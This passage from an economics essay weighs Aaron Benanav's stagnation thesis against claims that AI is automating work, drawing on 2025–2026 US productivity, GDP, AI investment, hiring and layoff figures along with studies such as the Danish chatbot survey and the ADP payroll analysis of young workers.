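Longer time horizons suggest that the first input is now too low. The second is harder to judge. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), coding agents made the early scepticism look outdated, but companies then found AI ruinously expensive when they tried to use it for everything. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework and adds an adoption timeline based on how comparable technologies spread. Its researchers warn that new data could change their estimates significantly. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent seems a reasonable estimate for the AI of 2024 but a poor guide to the next decade.

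The multiplication also leaves out faster research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, and with general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and lead to further inventions. They call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. Computers are a discouraging precedent. According to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), American output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but the surge then faded.

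### If services do become more productive

Suppose AI raises productivity growth in a rich country from 1.5 to 3 percent a year. The effect on work depends on output growth. If that rises to 3.5 percent, hours of work grow by about 0.5 percent a year, workers who lose one job can find another, and the economy is no longer stagnating. Benanav would then be right that AI causes no mass unemployment, but wrong about the reason.

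If output grows by only 2 percent, hours of work shrink by about 1 percent a year, and displacement does occur. Benanav could call this stagnation too, since output would lag behind productivity just as it did in American manufacturing after 2000. But the cause in manufacturing was slower output growth, whereas in this example output grows faster than before and work disappears because productivity growth has sped up even more. The automation theorists predicted this cause of job loss, and Benanav denies it in his stagnation thesis.

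Demand probably differs between services. Tawil quotes David Autor's view that demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless". Frey and Osborne are more doubtful about entertainment. They argue that people would probably not watch much more Netflix if it were cheaper and better, because the day has only so many hours.

In the Jacobin article *The AI Revolution Could Usher In a New Age of Stagnation*, Beuret (2026) uses Benanav's own intellectual sources to argue that successful AI would make stagnation worse. The article builds on the investment research firm Citrini's fictional account of an economic collapse in 2028. In Beuret's version, firms threatened by AI adopt it to defend their market share instead of leaving the market, and governments prop up their national AI companies. Services then suffer the overcapacity that Brenner found in manufacturing, with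 falling profits and little reason to invest.

Beuret also expects services to split. Call centres, basic accounting and routine coding would become highly productive and employ few people, while most of the remaining workers would crowd into badly paid jobs that AI cannot do. This would repeat Baumol's division between factories and services within the service sector, and could bring slow growth back. Suppose 10 percent of workers are in manufacturing, where productivity grows by 3 percent a year, 45 percent are in automated services growing by 4 percent, and 45 percent are in other services growing by 1 percent. Average productivity growth is then about 2.6 percent. If automated services later shrink to 15 percent of workers and the other services expand to 75 percent, the average falls to about 1.7 percent.

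Benanav could therefore keep much of his stagnation theory even if AI succeeds, but not his reassurance that few jobs will be lost. Beuret's bleaker conclusion, that total service employment would collapse, needs more support than a fictional scenario can give. Customers who pay less for accounting could spend the savings on other things, and Beuret does not show why they wouldn't.

### How fast could it happen?

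Offices need no new machinery to use language models, but they do have to integrate them into their work. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, lists regulation, data protection and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing workflows as reasons why most of the economy is slow to benefit, according to Fortune (2026). These obstacles are the office equivalent of the costs that confined robots to car plants. Electricity met the same difficulty, as Tawil recounts, because manufacturers had to redesign their factory floors to make the most of it, which took more than forty years.

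The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) generalized this observation in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) likewise expect transformative economic effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades". In later tests, which Tawil cites, they found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability.

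This supports Benanav's expectation of gradual change, but not his doubts about the technology. Narayanan calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. He also acknowledges that the framework might fail if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

Other forecasters, whom Tawil calls "the alarmed", expect much faster change. They think that within a decade AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions. They point to heavy investment in data centres, better training methods and the prospect that AI will automate its own development. Amodei, one of this group, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Academic economists in a survey that Tawil cites expected AI to improve significantly by 2030, but on average did not expect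 dramatically different economic outcomes.

Even if people alarmed by AI are right about its capabilities, hospitals and law firms might still change slowly. The strongest reason to doubt that delay is competition from new firms designed around AI, which have no old workflows to rebuild. Tawil notes the fear that such firms could force established rivals to cut staff faster. That is more plausible in software or accounting than in medicine, where licensing rules restrict who may do the work.

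Even the slow forecast is a problem for the stagnation thesis. If AI doubles output per hour in services over ten years, it adds 7.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth there. If the doubling takes forty years, it adds 1.7 points. Workers and schools would have far more time to adjust, but in a service sector where productivity had been growing by 1 percent a year, it would still grow more than twice as fast.

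## Do the figures since 2022 fit stagnation or automation?

If AI is already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should grow faster than before, and job losses should occur mainly in occupations whose tasks AI can do. The stagnation thesis implies that output and productivity both grow slowly and that hiring is weak in every kind of work, for roofers and nursery staff as much as for programmers.

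Stagnation and automation can happen at the same time. If hiring falls by 10 percent in jobs that AI cannot do and by 15 percent in jobs that it can, slow growth might explain the 10 percent fall common to both groups, and AI might explain the other 5 points. A study that compares workers exposed to AI with unexposed workers measures only those 5 points, so it can find evidence of automation but cannot rule out stagnation.

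A different weakness of national totals is that they barely change when a small group loses many jobs. If young people in the most exposed occupations made up 2 percent of all workers and 16 percent of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by only about 0.3 percent, too little to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a general-purpose technology. The technology gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change measurably only after that. Weak effects in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence of what to expect in 2030.

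### Similar arguments on other grounds

Several writers have judged AI job forecasts by similar reasoning without building on Benanav's work. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, also looks for technological change in the productivity figures, and argues that fast productivity growth has not historically coincided with high unemployment. Its best example is the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity growth rose sharply, and unemployment fell far enough to give most workers real pay rises. The institute blames bad labour markets on employers' power and on governments that tolerated weak demand. It agrees with Benanav that technology is not to blame, but is much more confident than he is that governments can fix the problem by boosting demand.

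In *Hierarchy of automation*, Roberts (2023) draws on Marx, Engels and Daron Acemoglu, and gives technology a larger role. Roberts cites Acemoglu's estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of changes in the American wage structure, and offshoring for 5 to 7 percent. Roberts also repeats Acemoglu's point that companies often automate where it raises profits but hardly raises productivity. A machine that costs $98 a day may replace a worker who costs $100, saving $2. If that worker then takes a less productive job elsewhere, the loss may not show up in Benanav's productivity test.

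### Output, productivity and jobs

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to official data in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose by 3.7 percent and hours worked by 0.1 percent. Quarterly figures vary widely, and growth over the whole year was a more typical 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

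US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The slow growth of the 2010s, which Benanav cited against the automation theorists, has ended, at least for now. But 2.2 percent is close to the average since 1947. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) expected growth of slightly over 2 percent for the quarter, which he noted would be well below the pace of the 1990s technology boom. Growth in the quarter was higher than he forecast, but the yearly rate was not.

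These figures are fairly strong evidence against continuing American stagnation, but only weak evidence for automation. The improvement began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Part of it also came from a revision in March 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. This helped raise the rate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

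GDP growth averaged about 2.2 percent over the four quarters from the third quarter of 2025, barely more than productivity growth, so hours worked hardly grew. Growth was 4.3 percent in the first of those quarters, 0.2 percent in the second, and 2.1 and 2.2 percent in the next two. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government had raised the 4.3 percent figure from an earlier estimate of 3.4 percent. The productivity figure came out before that revision, so it may rise as well.

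On Benanav's account, flat hours should mean too little work for the people who want it, but the American job market in late 2026 doesn't look like that. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment still dipped to 4 percent, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows revised gains of 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October, so the three-month average was a gain of 47,000. Firms had 7.5 million vacancies in September, more than the 6.9 million people who were unemployed in November.

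The slowdown in hours is probably due to a shortage of new workers. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics, interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), links it to slow growth of the labour force. Benanav faced the same difficulty in 2023, when labour supply explained much of the tight job market.

Low unemployment counts against a general shortage of work, but less strongly than it seems, because the stagnation thesis predicts bad jobs more than joblessness. It is stronger evidence against claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Chicago Booth Review quotes Dario Amodei's forecast that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. That could still happen, but the national rate has not started to rise toward that range.

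Pay is weaker than employment. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November, while consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October. A broader measure of hourly compensation outpaced prices by 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter, but productivity grew more than twice as much. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

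One would expect the labour share to fall if machines were taking over work. The Economic Policy Institute would also expect it to fall if employers were powerful, and Benanav would expect the same if workers had few good alternatives. Marketplace's economists also point to how few people are changing jobs, since workers often get a rise by moving. The wage figures therefore do little to distinguish automation from stagnation.

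These figures all come from the United States, but the stagnation thesis concerns rich countries in general. Germany's economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, although German firms could buy the same chatbots as American ones. This suggests that access to AI does not by itself end stagnation. Building AI may do more for growth than using it, and far more AI has been built in the United States.

### How much growth comes from building AI?

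Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Spending on computers and related equipment rose 37.4 percent, and spending on software rose 9.6 percent.

Much of this money goes abroad. If a company imports a server for $100,000, investment rises by $100,000 and net exports fall by the same amount, so GDP does not change. Economists who ignore imports therefore get very large estimates of what AI adds to growth. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. According to Gizmodo, Goldman Sachs concluded that AI added almost nothing to growth that year.

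Most other estimates fall in between. An economist quoted in Fortune (2026) attributed 0.3 points of growth to AI-related sectors in the first three quarters of 2025. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives figures for the next two quarters from Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board. Knightley (2026) made a similar calculation for the bank ING in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

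| Period | Source | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | 92%, without subtracting imports |
| First three quarters of 2025 | Fortune | 0.3 of 2.5 points (12%) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.14 points (0.75 before imports) |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 0.73 of 2.1 points (35%) |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 36% (44% before imports) |

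Two calculations that subtract imports both give about a third for the first half of 2026, so that is a reasonable estimate. Knightley suspects it is slightly too high, because official statistics do not separate AI servers from office computers.

Growth would not necessarily have been a third lower without AI, because data centres compete with other projects for builders, chips and credit, and some of those resources would otherwise have gone into houses and factories. According to Knightley, business investment outside computing and software was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row, up to the start of 2026. Baker mentions widespread reports of firms that cannot find construction workers, and notes that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, were rising at a rate of 13.1 percent.

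But the boom also makes shareholders richer, and they spend part of the gain. Knightley estimates that household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT appeared. If people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, they spend about $500 billion more over the period, or $144 billion a year (0.44 percent of GDP). This calculation attributes the entire gain to AI, so it probably overstates AI's effect.

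In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, written in late 2025, Storm calls data-centre investment the main source of growth in an "otherwise sclerotic" economy. Storm predicts a crash because AI companies' revenue cannot cover the cost of equipment that loses 20 to 30 percent of its value every year. The argument draws on company finances and stock-market history, and its conclusion is similar to that of Benanav's 2025 essay on the AI bubble. A year later, data-centre investment was still growing fast.

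The investment figures moderately favour the stagnation thesis. Building AI accounts for a third of the 2.2 percent growth, and it adds to growth whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Subtracting it leaves about 1.5 percent. But the figures are also hard to reconcile with Benanav's explanation of slow growth, in which firms invest little because they expect weak markets, since technology companies are now investing enormous sums. Benanav can reply that these companies are making a mistake, and whether they are depends on what their customers gain from AI.

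### What workers and firms do with AI

*Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 percent of American workers used generative AI by August 2025. Chicago Booth Review cites research showing that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

Companies were slower to reorganise around AI. Storm cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly two-thirds of organisations had not begun to use AI throughout the business. Only about one in 18 had integrated it deeply and credited it with more than 5 percent of earnings. These figures are more than a year old, and companies may have integrated AI further since.

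The most careful evidence on how chatbots affected jobs in their first two years comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes between chatbot users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

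If 37 percent of American workers each saved 3 percent of their time and turned all of it into extra output, productivity would rise by about 1.1 percent. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year. That gain would be useful but too small to stand out from the usual swings in productivity.

The Danish study is strong evidence that early chatbots did not cause large job losses among the people using them. It cannot show whether Denmark was stagnating, because slow growth would have affected users and non-users alike. It also predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, which do whole tasks, whereas the early chatbots mostly helped with parts of them.

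### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for automation is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Employers adjusted by employing fewer young people, while pay changed little.

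Two common explanations for the weaker demand for young programmers do not involve AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive to finance growth, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced demand on its own. Job postings for software developers peaked in the first half of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, which supports these explanations.

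Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered part of the objection by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time. If high interest rates make a company cut hiring by a tenth across all jobs, the jobs exposed to AI and those not exposed fall together, so the comparison cancels the effect. But the effect remains if the company responds to expensive credit by postponing new software projects while still filling receptionist jobs.

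A modest slowdown in hiring can cause a large fall in employment among the young. If a company has 100 employees of each age from 22 to 25, it must hire 100 people aged 22 every year to replace those who turn 26. If it hires only 80 a year, the group shrinks from 400 to 340 in three years, a fall of 15 percent, without any dismissals. The number of older employees hardly changes at first. Any long hiring slowdown would therefore reduce young employment while older employment stayed steady, whatever its cause, so the evidence that points to AI is the link between the decline and exposure to AI.

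The hiring slowdown extends well beyond jobs exposed to AI. Marketplace puts the American hiring rate at roughly its level of 2012 and 2013, and Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports little or no change in employment in any major industry that month. One month is weak evidence, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists found the November figures hard to reconcile with other indicators. Still, a broad slowdown with an extra fall among exposed young workers is close to the mixed case of 10 and 15 percent described above.

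AI may even be causing some of the broad slowdown by raising interest rates. Baker reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in long-term rates, though he is not sure he agrees. If that view is right, spending on data centres is making it more expensive for builders and shops to borrow and hire, and AI is reducing employment in jobs it cannot do.

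Other figures on graduates are less informative. Knightley reports that 9.7 percent of recent graduates aged 20 to 24 were unemployed in July 2026, against 2.7 percent of all graduates. New graduates always have higher unemployment, especially in July, when many have just started looking. The July figures don't show whether this gap has widened since 2022, which is what matters. LinkedIn's count of entry-level hiring for graduates has fallen 17 percent since 2019, but that starting point is too early to isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

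Employers' accounts suggest that AI has had a small effect on hiring. In April 2026, most districts in the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a regular collection of reports from local businesses, saw no significant change in staffing because of AI, though some said it had let firms delay or reduce hiring. Together with the payroll study, this is moderate evidence that AI has eliminated some entry-level jobs, but not that demand for labour has collapsed generally. Exposure to AI alone is a poor guide to which occupation will lose jobs next. According to Chicago Booth Review, hospitals now use hundreds of AI imaging products and cannot find enough radiologists, ten years after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training them.

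### Layoffs attributed to AI

Companies increasingly cite AI as a reason for cutting staff. By August 2026, AI had been the leading stated reason for announced American job cuts for five months in a row, according to counts by the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Knightley reports. Employers cited it for 112,713 cuts, or 24 percent of the total.

The job cuts attributed to AI are few compared with ordinary turnover. All of them together equal only 7 percent of the 1.6 million people American employers laid off or discharged in September 2026 alone.

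The reasons companies give for layoffs are also unreliable. Challenger warns that naming AI can please investors but put off current and future employees, so some companies have a motive to exaggerate its role and others to hide it. A firm that hired too many people in 2021, for example, would rather tell shareholders that AI is behind its layoffs than admit that it overhired.

Block's decision in 2026 to cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 is so far weak evidence for automation. If AI really replaced those workers, Block should be able to serve as many customers and release as many products as before, without handing the work to contractors or quietly rehiring. Even then, Block may have had more staff than it needed before the cuts. The announcement doesn't yet show that the company can manage with far fewer people, only that it was willing to bet on it, which may affect what other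 firms try.
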